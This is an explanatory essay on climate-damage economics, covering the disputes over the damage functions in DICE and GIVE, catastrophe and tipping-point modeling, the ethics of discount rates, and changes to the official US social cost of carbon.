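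Neither survey has won general acceptance. Barrage and Nordhaus have reservations about Howard and Sterner's sample and procedures, and Tol thinks Howard and Sterner misread some papers and counted some estimates twice. The EPA nevertheless used their analysis in its 2023 SCC estimates, as Howard (2026) told a workshop in Gothenburg. He added that the surveys still differed. *Between Two Worlds* (2022), a working paper on the disagreement, points out that Nordhaus used both damage functions in his Nobel paper to show how uncertain damages are. An update of Howard and Sterner's data puts non-catastrophic damage at between 3.2 and 9.2 percent at 3 °C, depending on how the analyst treats effects on growth. The bottom of that range is close to the DICE figure.

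Nordhaus and Moffat explain why pooling studies of climate damage works less well than pooling medical trials. Each trial of a drug is a separate sample of similar patients, so the pooled result of five trials is more reliable than any single one. Studies of climate damage borrow from one another and cover different sets of harms, so pooling them does not cancel their errors in the same way, and someone has to decide which ones to count. Tol's *A Meta-Analysis of the Total Economic Impact of Climate Change* has a much wider confidence interval than his earlier surveys because it includes more data, although its central estimate is now a loss at every level of warming.

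### "Out of thin air"

The economist Robert Pindyck wrote in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015) that the DICE damage function was "made up out of thin air", without theory or data to support it. He knew of the weather studies but argued that they cannot be used to calibrate a damage function, because they cover short periods and small fluctuations and so cannot show what happens in the 20 or 50 years after a rise of 5 °C.

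The charge is false if taken literally, because Nordhaus had calibrated the function to published estimates. But the version of DICE that was current in 2015 rested on Tol's 2009 survey, half of which Nordhaus later failed to confirm, and on a 25 percent addition based on judgment. Pindyck is also right that theory does not determine the shape of the curve. He asked why damage should rise with the square of temperature rather than, say, the cube. A cubic curve through the same 3.12 percent at 3 °C would put the loss at 0.9 percent instead of 1.4 percent at 2 °C, and at 7.4 percent instead of 5.5 percent at 4 °C. When Nordhaus and Moffat estimated the exponent from their data, it averaged about 1.3, which gives a flatter curve than either. They kept the square as a reasonable approximation.

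Newer empirical work is the best reply to Pindyck. The Climate Impact Lab, a group of economists and climate scientists, began from the complaint that the official models were out of date. Greenstone (2023), in *Global and Local Climate Damages*, quotes a 2017 finding by the US National Academies that much of the research behind those models was "dated". The Lab matches local records of deaths, energy use and harvests with local temperatures. It lets the effect of heat vary with a place's income and usual climate, so it can estimate adaptation from data.

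GIVE, the model by Rennert and colleagues, also builds its damage estimate from recent research. It has separate damage functions for deaths from heat and cold, agriculture, energy use in buildings, and sea-level rise. Deaths account for $90 of its $185 a ton, and agriculture for $84. This is an improvement on using one equation for all damage, because epidemiologists can check the link between heat and deaths, and agronomists can check the link between heat and yields. But the model also needs a dollar value for each death, which epidemiologists can't supply.

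GIVE and DICE produce similar estimates at the same discount rate, and Barrage and Nordhaus find that draft EPA estimates also agree closely with theirs. This agreement is less reassuring than it seems because the totals include different components. About a third of the damage in DICE comes from tipping points and another sixth from the judgmental adjustment, and GIVE has no separate term for either. If Rennert and colleagues are right about their four sectors, adding the harms they left out would probably raise the total well above either model's current estimate.

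The newer groups also disagree about some individual sectors. In GIVE, warming raises spending on energy, which adds $9 to the SCC. Rode, Carleton and colleagues (2021), working with the Climate Impact Lab, found in *Estimating a social cost of carbon for global energy consumption* that an extra ton of carbon dioxide slightly reduces the world's energy spending.

Two other lines of work estimate much greater losses. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* (van der Wijst, Bosello and Dasgupta, 2023) uses damage curves based on models of physical impacts, which imply a loss of 10 to 12 percent of output by 2100 with 3 °C of warming. This estimate leaves out health, biodiversity and tipping points. Bosello also led a 2012 study that estimated a loss of 0.5 percent at 1.9 °C, which Nordhaus and Moffat gave full weight as an "excellent approach". If damage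 rises with the square of temperature, the 2012 figure implies a loss of about 1.2 percent at 3 °C, roughly a tenth of the later estimate.

In a working paper of May 2024, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that 1 °C of global warming lowers world output by 12 percent, and put the SCC at $1,056 a ton. The DICE function gives a loss of 0.35 percent for the same warming. Most weather studies compare countries with one another in the same year, so they cancel out anything that affects the whole world at once. Bilal and Känzig instead measured how world output changes after years in which the global average temperature is unusually high. They attribute the difference from earlier work to extreme weather, which follows global temperature more closely than any one country's temperature. Their argument for using global temperature is serious, but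 there is only one world to observe, with about sixty years of usable data, so it is hard to separate the effect of a warm year from whatever else happened to the world economy at the time.

### The retraction of a prominent estimate

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a weather-based estimate in *Nature*. They projected that climate change would cost the world $38 trillion a year by 2049, with incomes 19 percent lower than they would otherwise be. Two published critiques led them to retract the paper on December 3, 2025 (Retraction Watch 2025).

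The first critique concerned anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. Kotz and colleagues had projected that climate change would lower world output in 2100 by 62 percent, about three times the loss in similar earlier studies. Without Uzbekistan, their method gave a result close to those of the earlier studies. In the other critique, Christof Schötz argued that the paper understated its uncertainty. Regions in the same economic zone tend to do well or badly together, so data from a hundred of them contain much less information than a hundred independent observations would. He argued that the results were not statistically significant after a proper correction for this.

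Kotz and colleagues changed both the data and the method. Their new central estimate is a 17 percent loss of income by mid-century, down from 19 percent, with a wider range. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), Kotz and colleagues will submit a new version for peer review. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores many strong correlations. The small difference between the two estimates is also weaker support for the original than it appears, because the effect of the new data could have offset the effect of the new method.

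DICE-2023 predates the paper, so the retraction does not affect its 3.12 percent figure. But the retraction does show how fragile a global estimate from weather data can be, since one country's records can change the result for 2100 by a factor of about three. Peer review at a leading journal missed the problem, and according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, a network of central banks and financial supervisors had already built the estimate into its climate scenarios. Outside researchers were still able to find the fault and publish it within sixteen months because they had data and a method to examine, whereas critics of the judgmental adjustment in DICE have nothing comparable to check.

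## What the models say about catastrophe

The disputes over damage described so far mostly concern warming of about 3 °C. A government also has reason to ask about 5 or 6 °C, because DICE projects 3.8 °C by 2100 under current policies, with emissions still high, and the climate may respond more strongly to carbon dioxide than the model's central estimate. The DICE damage function gives a loss for any temperature, but its figure for 6 °C, 12.5 percent of output, has much less evidence behind it than its figure for 2 °C.

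### Three curves that agree at 3 °C

The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a different damage function in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012):

Ω = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T / 20.46)² + (T / 6.081)^6.754)

The squared term keeps the curve close to Nordhaus's at low temperatures. The term with the large exponent adds less than one percentage point to the loss at 3 °C but accounts for most of it by 6 °C. Weitzman chose the parameters so that the world would lose half its output at 6 °C and 99 percent at 12 °C. The table compares his function with the one in DICE and with a cubic curve that gives the same loss as DICE at 3 °C.

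| Warming | DICE (square) | Cubic | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 2 °C | 1.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 3.1% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 5.5% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| 6 °C | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

Up to 3 °C, the curves differ by at most about half a percentage point. The margin of error in Nordhaus and Moffat's survey was more than four times as wide, so its data can't show which curve is right. At 6 °C, the largest loss is four times the smallest. Measurements of damage over a range of temperatures can help predict damage within that range, but they don't show at what temperature it would become catastrophic.

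The difference matters even if 6 °C is unlikely. If its probability is 5 percent, it adds 0.6 percent of output to the expected loss with the DICE curve and 2.5 percent with Weitzman's. The latter is almost as much as the DICE estimate of the loss from a warming of 3 °C that is certain to happen.

Economists have published a few estimates for higher temperatures, but they are inconclusive. *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) examines 19 estimates that the IPCC collected in 2014. The highest temperature among them is 5.4 °C, for which Roson and van der Mensbrugghe estimated a loss of 6.1 percent. They stated that they had not taken catastrophic events or extreme weather into account, so their figure excludes much of what might make 5.4 °C catastrophic.

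Studies of past weather also have to extrapolate. Keen and colleagues describe two, each based on about half a century of data. One puts the loss by 2100 at 7 percent and the other at 23 percent. Neal (2025) finds that the projected loss in 2100 under very high emissions rises from about 11 percent to about 40 percent when the statistical model includes global as well as local weather. Including global weather may improve the method, but no economy has yet experienced the conditions being projected.

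Physical science can show things about extreme heat that economic records cannot, such as how much combined heat and humidity people can survive. Keen and colleagues quote the climate scientists Sherwood and Huber, who observed that economists typically put the damage from 10 °C of warming at 10 to 30 percent of world output, although that much warming might make nearly half of the habitable land uninhabitable. This is a strong reason to doubt the low estimates, but it doesn't give a percentage to replace them, because the loss would also depend on where people went and whether other countries let them in.

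### The dismal theorem

Weitzman had already argued that the problem went deeper than the choice of curve. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he set out what he called the dismal theorem, which gives conditions under which the expected loss has no finite bound. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and the records are short. An analyst has to estimate both the average response and the spread around it, and uncertainty about the spread makes extreme values more probable than a bell curve would imply.
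2. The resulting distribution has a "fat tail". As the warming gets more extreme its probability keeps falling, but more slowly than an exponential curve.
3. Each further degree of warming removes a share of whatever consumption remains, so consumption can come as close to zero as we like.
4. The value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get poorer. In DICE, it rises 2.8-fold each time consumption halves.
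5. To find the expected value of an extra dollar in the future, the analyst multiplies its value in each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. In a fat tail, the value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, and the sum grows without limit.

Suppose, for example, that each further step of warming halves consumption and that the probability of ending at step *n* is proportional to 1/*n*⁵. The fifth step then adds only 2 percent as much to the sum as the first. But the fourteenth adds more than the first, the twentieth adds over a hundred times as much, and the contributions keep growing, so the sum is infinite. With a bell curve, the probability would shrink by an ever larger factor at each step, and the sum would be finite.

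Taken literally, the theorem implies that people today should give up almost everything to secure a little more consumption for the future. Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that it holds only under special conditions. He objected mainly to the fourth step. If the value of a dollar has no upper limit as consumption approaches zero, society should spend an enormous amount to remove even a tiny risk of extinction, and people don't behave as if they believed this. If that value has an upper limit, the expected loss is finite. He also argued that governments could change course if the climate turned out to be very sensitive, so a catastrophe would require a failure of policy as well as bad luck.

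The example supports part of this objection. After fourteen halvings, consumption is about one sixteen-thousandth of its starting level. Nobody could live on that, so the part of the sum that grows without limit describes a world in which everyone is already dead. Weitzman recognized this difficulty and considered setting a minimum level of consumption, linked to what society would pay to avoid extinction. The expected loss is then finite, but its size depends heavily on that minimum, and nobody has a good way of choosing it.

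The theorem assumes a fat tail but can't prove that the real probabilities have one, so it doesn't show that climate change justifies unlimited spending. It also can't rank climate change against other dangers, because the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending on any hazard with a fat enough tail, including the side effects of a climate policy.

Nordhaus's reply does not refute a narrower conclusion. If there is a fat tail, improbable outcomes can determine most of the expected loss, and more data on moderate warming will do little to improve estimates of them. Modelers who run DICE with a central value for each input leave those outcomes out of the calculation. This may still be reasonable for comparing two carbon taxes in a world that warms by 2 or 3 °C, but the result is of little use in deciding how much to spend on insurance against 6 °C.

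### Tipping points

Damage might also jump at a threshold instead of rising smoothly. Many climate scientists expect parts of the climate system to behave this way, so a modeler could try to take the thresholds from them. Nordhaus did this, but the climate scientist Timothy Lenton has objected to how Nordhaus read the evidence.

In the manual for the 2013 version of DICE, Nordhaus wrote that leaving out sharp thresholds was consistent with a 2008 survey by Lenton and others. In *The Climate Casino*, a book from the same year, he wrote that the survey had found no critical tipping element with a time horizon of less than 300 years until warming reached at least 3 °C. Keen and colleagues, including Lenton, reply that the survey named Arctic summer sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet as the greatest threats, with thresholds between 0.5 and 2 °C. Greenland could pass its threshold this century,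 and the 300 years was the time its ice would then take to melt.

Nordhaus could still have argued that slow melting does limited economic harm in this century, or that losing the sea ice would cost little, but the survey contained no such judgments about cost. The case weakens the argument that a model's builder becomes an expert on the whole question by combining what the component experts know, because whoever combines their findings still has to interpret them and may do so incorrectly.

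Earlier versions of DICE explicitly included a catastrophe. According to Keen and colleagues, Nordhaus considered a shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. He first assumed that a shutdown would cost 25 percent of world output, and later raised this to 30 percent. He put its probability at 0.6 percent at 3 °C of warming and 3.4 percent at 6 °C. A 0.6 percent chance of losing 30 percent is an expected loss of less than 0.2 percent. But Nordhaus assumed that people strongly dislike risk, and calculated that they would pay 1 percent of output to avoid the danger at 3 °C and 7 percent at 6 °C. This event made up about half of the total damage at 3 °C, so the total depended heavily on a very small probability that is hard to estimate.

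The current version takes its 1 percent for tipping points from *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), in which Simon Dietz and colleagues simulated eight tipping points together, including thawing permafrost, the loss of the Amazon forest, melting ice sheets and changes in the Indian monsoon. They took the physical behavior from published studies and translated it into changes in temperature, sea level and consumption. In their main results, tipping points raise the SCC by about 25 percent, with roughly a one-in-ten chance that they more than double it. Tipping points also lower consumption by about 1 percent at 3 °C of warming and 1.4 percent at 6 °C.

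DICE scales damage with the square of temperature, so its 1 percent at 3 °C grows to 4 percent at 6 °C. That is well above the finding of its source, Dietz and colleagues, but only because the modelers applied one curve to the whole total.

Keen, Lenton and others objected in a 2022 letter to the journal that such small losses could not be reconciled with the science of tipping points. It is hard to see how the world could lose the Amazon forest and large parts of its ice sheets and end up only 1.4 percent poorer. The figure makes more sense as a sum of the particular effects that Dietz and colleagues modeled. For example, a weaker Atlantic circulation cools some countries, which reduces their damage from warming, but it could also disrupt rainfall and farming in ways that a temperature-based calculation would miss. Dietz and colleagues replied that the modeling was informative and that their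 estimates were probably a lower bound.

That is a fair defense of the study, but it makes the figure less suitable for DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus use the figure as part of a central estimate, with only their half-percent judgmental adjustment to cover this and every other omission. Keen and colleagues cite a 2016 study that Lenton co-wrote, which added tipping points to DICE using probabilities from a survey of climate scientists. The SCC rose more than eightfold. Evidence about when ice sheets or currents might tip cannot by itself explain the gap between 25 percent and a factor of eight, because both results also depend on the modelers' assumptions about economic harm and attitudes to risk.

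### Whether DICE can produce a collapse

Keen and colleagues also argue that DICE cannot generate an economic collapse, however severe the damages. They tested this by raising the damage coefficient in the 2017 version from 0.00236 to as much as 0.19236 and solving for the best policy each time. At the highest coefficient, the program stopped with an error message. At 0.18236, the highest that still produced a solution, climate damage took 98 percent of output at 2.3 °C of warming, and the economy stagnated for a long time before growing again. At 0.16236, the economy caught up with Nordhaus's standard run by 2500.

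The economy recovers because a climate disaster cannot reduce productivity or population in the model's production function. It can destroy capital, but losing 99 percent of capital would still leave about 25 percent of gross output, because 0.01^0.3 is about 0.25. In the severe run, capital fell to one-twentieth of a year's output, compared with more than three years' output in the United States in 2019. The economy then recovered through the model's fixed growth in productivity. The model also allows governments to remove carbon from the air on a large scale from 2160. This speeds the recovery, but Keen and colleagues found that the economy recovered without it.

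Keen and colleagues' claim is too strong as stated. In the severe run, consumption falls below $400 a person per year, which they concede may be too little to live on. Most people would call that a collapse, even if growth resumed a century later. DICE cannot show the resulting deaths because its population path is fixed.

All these runs also assume optimal policy. The model's planner foresees the damage and eliminates industrial emissions at once, which keeps warming just below the point of total loss. With a coefficient of 0.18236, the damage function reaches 100 percent at 2.34 °C. If governments kept to current policies, warming would pass that temperature and the equations would leave no output to consume or invest. The test therefore shows how a planner with perfect foresight avoids complete ruin, not that the economy in DICE survives any amount of warming.

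Other economists have changed the model's structure. Dietz and Nicholas Stern let climate damage reduce capital and productivity as well as current output, and tried steeper damage functions. Keen and colleagues report that consumption then fell further, and that in some runs the best policy reached net zero emissions about a century earlier than in standard DICE. So the model can support very strict climate policy under different assumptions. Keen and colleagues expect growth to return eventually in Dietz and Stern's version too.

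DICE assumes continued growth, so its results would show growth whether or not the real economy could survive the warming. They are therefore not evidence that a collapse will not happen. A defender of DICE can reasonably say that a model of collapse would need reliable equations for wars, famines and failing governments, which nobody has.

### What climate scientists told the Exeter researchers

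Climate scientists may be able to help estimate the damage at high temperatures if economic data cannot determine it. Researchers at the University of Exeter consulted 68 climate scientists for *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, a report by Jesse Abrams, Sam Xiaocheng Hu and Ben Dickenson Bampton. The researchers published it in February 2026 with Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank. According to Carbon Tracker's *Media Resources*, the scientists worked in 12 countries and gave their views anonymously through a survey and workshops.

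The scientists broadly agreed that current damage functions underestimate the risk. They objected to using average global temperature, because heatwaves, floods and droughts do most of the harm and may barely change the average. They also criticized relying on GDP, because it leaves out many deaths and can rise after a disaster as people rebuild. Carbon Tracker's *Key Resources* adds that point estimates can look precise while becoming less reliable as the world warms, which the three curves also illustrate.

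The report's own damage function combines several possible curves, each assigned a probability. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary for investors, gives a loss of 44 to 88 percent at 3 °C, and elsewhere 43 to 88 percent for 3 to 4 °C. Even the lowest of these figures is about fourteen times the DICE figure for 3 °C. The summary also notes that records of past disasters cannot show which curve is right, so the high losses come mainly from expert judgment and from how the researchers converted it into equations.

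Climate scientists are component experts on whether 3 °C would destabilize an ice sheet, but not on how much it would reduce world output, and many of them seem to have known this. Net Zero Investor's *‘Toolkit is broken’* reports that the participants were reluctant to comment outside their own disciplines, and quotes the Exeter researchers as calling this "an important finding itself". The scientists' reluctance is a good reason to trust what they said about the climate, and to be cautious about a figure for lost output derived from their answers.

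Their criticism of the models can be right even if the 44 to 88 percent range is wrong. A damage function can summarize moderate warming usefully but contain no information about 6 °C. Its low figure for 6 °C is then not evidence that the loss would be low, and replacing it with a high figure does not supply the missing evidence. Pindyck has proposed asking experts directly for the probabilities of extreme losses, and *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* develops this approach. Carbon Tracker recommends that financial regulators stop trying to price climate risk precisely and instead check whether the financial system could withstand very bad outcomes. A regulator can run such a test without knowing the probability of each outcome, but would still need some idea of the odds to decide how much to spend on protection.

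## The discount rate as an ethical input

Economists could agree on the damage at every temperature and still disagree about the SCC. Most of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide falls on people who will live decades or centuries from now, so someone has to decide how much a later loss counts against a present cost. At the discount rate used in DICE, a $5 loss in 2100 counted as 24 cents in 2020.

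### The Ramsey rule

DICE gets its discount rate from the Ramsey rule, which economists trace to a 1928 paper on saving by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. The rule follows from the model's welfare function. The discount rate is the r at which giving up one dollar of consumption this year for 1 + r dollars of consumption next year leaves welfare unchanged.

1. Next year's wellbeing counts for less because it is later, so the economist divides it by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the pure rate of time preference.
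2. People will also be richer next year. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, an extra dollar adds less wellbeing than it does now, by a factor of (1 + g)^η. Here η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar shrinks as people get richer.
3. People therefore break even when 1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^η.
4. When the rates are small, this is very close to r = ρ + η × g.

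With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1.5, Barrage and Nordhaus report an average discount rate of 3.9 percent a year between 2020 and 2100, which implies average growth of about 1.9 percent. The rate falls from 4.5 to 3.4 percent over that period as growth slows. Pure time preference accounts for 1 point of the 3.9, and the other 2.9 points come from the assumption that later generations will be richer. If consumption instead shrank by 1 percent a year, the same parameters would give a discount rate of minus 0.5 percent, and a dollar lost in the future would count for more than a dollar lost today.

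The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, used a ρ of about 0.1 percent, an η of 1 and growth of about 1.3 percent, for a discount rate of about 1.4 percent. Stern included the 0.1 percent to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy the benefits, not because of impatience. It amounts to a risk of extinction of almost 10 percent per century.

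At a discount rate of 3.9 percent, $1,000 of harm in 100 years is worth about $22 today. At 1.4 percent, it is worth about $249. Stern's ρ and η combined with the growth forecast in DICE would give a rate of about 2 percent, at which the same harm is worth $138. The two ethical parameters therefore account for a factor of about six in the elevenfold gap, and the growth forecast accounts for a factor of a little under two.

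The ethical parameters matter even more for climate damage than this example implies, because DICE treats damage as a share of output, so damage grows with the economy. Subtracting that growth from the discount rate gives an effective rate of ρ + (η − 1) × g. *Simple Rules for Climate Policy and Integrated Assessment* shows this adjustment with slightly older DICE values. A ρ of 1.5 percent, an η of 1.45 and growth of 2 percent give a discount rate of 4.4 percent and an effective rate of 2.4 percent. With Stern's η of 1, growth cancels out and the effective rate is just his ρ of 0.1 percent. Leaving population growth aside, a loss of 1 percent of output in a hundred years keeps about 90 percent of its weight with Stern's values and about 14 percent with those of DICE-2023.

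### What the rate does to the SCC

Barrage and Nordhaus also ran DICE at five constant discount rates, and had the model find the best policy at each.

| Discount rate | SCC for 2020 | Emissions prevented in 2050 | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $33 | 30% | 3.0 °C |
| 4% | $51 | 36% | 2.9 °C |
| 3% | $87 | 47% | 2.6 °C |
| 2% | $170 | 64% | 2.2 °C |
| 1% | $429 | 72% | 1.9 °C |

Lowering the discount rate from 5 percent to 1 percent multiplies the social cost of carbon (SCC) by 13, whereas replacing the DICE damage estimate with one almost three times as large multiplied it by only 2.5. The published version of the model is even more sensitive to the discount rate. Barrage and Nordhaus report an SCC of $32 at 5 percent and $485 at 1 percent. Pindyck argues that modelers can obtain almost any SCC they like because they are free to choose inputs such as the discount rate.

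A lower discount rate also raises emissions at first, because people who care more about the future save and invest more, which makes the economy larger. In 2025, carbon dioxide emissions are 48 billion tons in the 1 percent run, compared with 43 billion in the 5 percent run.

The pattern holds across other models. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, a statistical analysis of published estimates, finds that raising ρ by one percentage point lowers the SCC by $112 per ton of carbon, or about $31 per ton of carbon dioxide. Raising η by 1 lowers it by about $12 per ton of carbon dioxide.

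The discount rate has less influence on some other results. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* tried a wide range of values for ρ and η, including those in the 2013 version of DICE, in a model with different estimates of damage and climate response. For all but a few unusual combinations, the best policy kept warming to around 2 °C or less. A government may therefore not need to settle the discount rate to judge whether the Paris target is reasonable, but it does need to settle the rate to set a price per ton.

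### Markets or ethics

The Stern Review recommended fast, deep cuts in emissions. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, many economists criticized it, and Nordhaus used DICE to argue for a smaller estimate of the damage. Much of the dispute was about where the discount rate should come from.

Nordhaus takes the discount rate from market interest rates and returns on capital. The main argument for this approach is that climate policy competes with other investments. Stern's rate would justify spending $249 today to prevent $1,000 of harm in a hundred years. A government that instead invested the $249 at 3.9 percent could leave the people of that time about $11,400.

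This comparison assumes that somebody invests the money, reinvests the returns for a century and then gives the proceeds to the people harmed by warming. No such fund exists, and a government that created one could not stop a later government from spending it. If the real alternative to climate policy is more consumption now, the return on capital does not show that future people would be better off without the policy. Market rates also reflect only the choices of people alive today, such as how someone saving for retirement weighs her own later years against the present, and not the preferences of anyone born in 2090.

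Stern and the philosopher John Broome start from what one generation owes another. In their view, a person's wellbeing does not matter less just because she is born later. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* summarizes the usual argument that people's impatience about their own lives does not entitle them to discount the welfare of others. Stern and Broome still discount for growth, because an extra dollar does less for someone who is already rich. They disagree with Nordhaus about the parameters, not about whether to discount.

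Nordhaus replied with a thought experiment in his 2007 review of Stern's work. In it, scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will reduce consumption by 0.1 percent every year from 2200 onward. With Stern's values, people today should be willing to give up 56 percent of one year's consumption to remove it. With the values in DICE-2023, and growth continuing at 1.9 percent, the figure is about 0.1 percent, or nine hours of world consumption.

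It seems absurd to give up more than half a year's consumption to spare much richer people a loss they would barely notice. But over a third of the total comes from losses after the year 3200, so a reader who rejects the answer may be objecting to the endless time horizon rather than to the equal treatment of generations. Nine hours of consumption also seems very little to give up to prevent a permanent loss.

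Treating generations equally does not by itself lead to a low discount rate. Someone who sets ρ at 0.1 percent might still set η at 2 because she cares strongly about equality and objects to asking poorer people today to pay for the benefit of richer people later. With the growth in DICE, her discount rate would be about 4 percent, slightly higher than Nordhaus's.

### Whether the market approach is morally neutral

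Barrage and Nordhaus compare themselves to a marine biologist, but in the same paper they call ρ and η "central normative parameters". The published article keeps that phrase but omits the comparison from its main text.

Barrage and Nordhaus's working paper illustrates the difficulty. It lowered ρ from 1.5 to 1 percent and raised η from 1.45 to 1.5 because market interest rates had fallen. The change is reasonable as a description of markets, but it also raised the weight on wellbeing a century from now from 23 to 37 percent of the weight on wellbeing today. A fall in interest rates is a strange reason to give the wellbeing of people living then 60 percent more weight.

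Market data also cannot determine ρ and η separately. The egalitarian with a ρ of 0.1 percent and an η of 2 matches the average rate in DICE about as well as Barrage and Nordhaus do. The two sets of values give similar discount rates only while growth continues. If growth stopped, her discount rate would be 0.1 percent and theirs would be 1 percent, so they would disagree sharply about climate change bad enough to end growth, even though both views fit the same interest rates.

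There is also no single market rate. In the published version of DICE, Barrage and Nordhaus assume that a riskless investment earns 2 percent a year and that the average risky investment earns 5 percentage points more. They treat climate investments as half as risky as the average, which gives a near-term rate of 2 + 0.5 × 5, or 4.5 percent. Some economists believe that cutting emissions pays off most when the economy does badly, which would put the near-term rate below 2 percent. At a constant 2 percent, the social cost of carbon in the published model is $176 instead of $50.

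Nordhaus can fairly say that he is describing how people trade the present against the future, not endorsing it. A regulator who uses the resulting social cost of carbon goes further by giving future people the weight that the market implies. She could argue that a democratic government should follow its citizens' preferences, or that public money should go where it earns the most. Both positions are respectable, but they are moral and political, and interest rates cannot show that they are right.

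### Who is an expert on the rate

Economists have expertise on growth and returns to capital. They can also work out what a given ρ and η would commit someone to, as Nordhaus did with the wrinkle. It is less clear that anybody has expertise on what ρ should be.

In 2018, Moritz Drupp and three colleagues published a survey of more than 200 economists who specialize in discounting. The median respondent recommended a discount rate of 2 percent for long-term public projects. More than three quarters found 2 percent acceptable, and over 90 percent accepted some rate between 1 and 3 percent. The average rate in DICE is outside that range. The economists agreed less about pure time preference. Their most common answer was zero, as Stern and Broome would recommend, but the median was 0.5 percent and the mean 1.1 percent.

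Frikk Nesje, one of the four, later led a similar survey of philosophers. The title of the 2023 paper gives its main result: *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. This agreement is useful to a government because a policy that both groups support does not depend on which group's reasons are correct, but it is weaker evidence that either group knows the right rate. Temperature records can prove climate scientists wrong about how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, even when they all agree, but no observation could prove a pure rate of time preference wrong. The surveys therefore measure what informed people favor after thinking about the question.

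Some economists have tried to combine the differing views instead of choosing among them. Martin Weitzman asked 2,160 economists for their preferred discount rates and averaged the weights those rates give to future losses, a method he called gamma discounting. Suppose one person favors 1 percent and another 7 percent. Over a single year, the average of their weights corresponds to a rate of about 3.9 percent. Over a century, it corresponds to a rate of only 1.7 percent, because the person who favors 7 percent gives a loss almost no weight and the average depends almost entirely on the other person. Counting everyone equally therefore gives the people who favor low rates the most influence over the long-run rate.

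*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) objects that economists' preferences are not representative, and instead uses data on almost 80,000 people in 76 countries. That is a clear improvement if the discount rate should reflect what people want. But if it should reflect what the present generation owes to later ones, a survey, like the market, leaves out the people who will bear most of the harm. Choosing whom to ask therefore already requires a view on whether the discount rate is a question about preferences or obligations.

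### Visible parameters and hidden values

Frisch (2013), in *Modeling climate policies*, argues that some of the assumptions in IAMs are "intrinsically normative" and reflect the modeler's own value judgments. He accepts IAMs as "toy models" but considers it highly problematic to use them to find the best policy. Tavoni and Valente (2022), in *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Modeling of Climate Change*, conclude that the normative parts of the models are more uncertain and less well understood than the physical and economic parts.

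For *Modeling climate change impacts at the science-policy boundary*, Beck (2017) interviewed model developers and watched them work. The developers acknowledged that some of their choices were partly normative. Beck does not think this disqualifies the models, because no model is free of values. She recommends that modelers state their value-laden assumptions openly and present their results as conditional on them.

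Making the discount rate explicit is also the best reply to Frisch. A minister who rejects a climate policy as too expensive has put some weight on people in 2100, but nobody can say how much. In DICE, the weight is a number, so a critic can find it, change it and rerun the model. Barrage and Nordhaus did this themselves when they published the social cost of carbon at five discount rates. Stern and Nordhaus could trace so much of their disagreement to the discount rate only because it was explicit.

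Publishing a parameter does not make it neutral, however. In an article from Beck's thesis, she and Tobias Krueger suggest that past modeling choices establish ethical norms for later modelers. Two papers show signs of this. *Simple Rules for Climate Policy and Integrated Assessment* takes its ethical parameters from DICE and its regional version, RICE. *The impact of human health co-benefits on evaluations of global climate policy* uses the RICE default of 1.5 percent for ρ in its main results, while noting that this is near the top of the range the IPCC highlights. It also tests 0.1 percent, but readers are more likely to remember the main result.

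A visible parameter can also distract from values elsewhere in the model. In DICE, η reduces the weight of losses to later people because they are richer, but the model has only one region, so it cannot give extra weight to the losses of poor people today. A user who sets ρ to zero may believe she has removed the unfairness from the model, when she has removed only the part that ρ controls.

Stern now thinks the debate has put too much emphasis on discounting. In *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021) argue that IAMs concentrate on trade-offs between generations when the main issue is the risk of extreme harm. They prefer a "guardrail" approach, in which governments choose a limit on warming that avoids the worst risks and then check that the cost is acceptable. This makes sense when nobody can estimate the damage at high temperatures.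 It still requires a judgment about how much people today should pay to protect people later, though a government can call a cost "acceptable" without putting a number on that judgment.

### The official US figure from 2010 to 2026

The American record is a test of whether making such choices visible helps. US agencies changed the official social cost of carbon several times, and the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) gives enough detail to separate most of the reasons for the changes. The table shows estimates for a ton emitted in 2030. The 2016 estimate is from Stern and colleagues.

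| Year | SCC for 2030 | Discount rate | Harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $50 (2007 dollars) | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| 2016 | $50 (2007 dollars) | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2019 | $8 (2016 dollars) | 3% | US only |
| 2019 | $1 (2016 dollars) | 7% | US only |
| 2021 | $89 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| 2023 | $140 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| 2023 | $380 (2020 dollars) | 1.5% | Worldwide |

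The figures for 2010 and 2021 use the same discount rate and both count harm worldwide. The 2010 figure is about $61 in 2020 dollars, so the estimate rose by almost half. Between the two estimates, the interagency working group that produced them adopted newer versions of DICE, PAGE and FUND.

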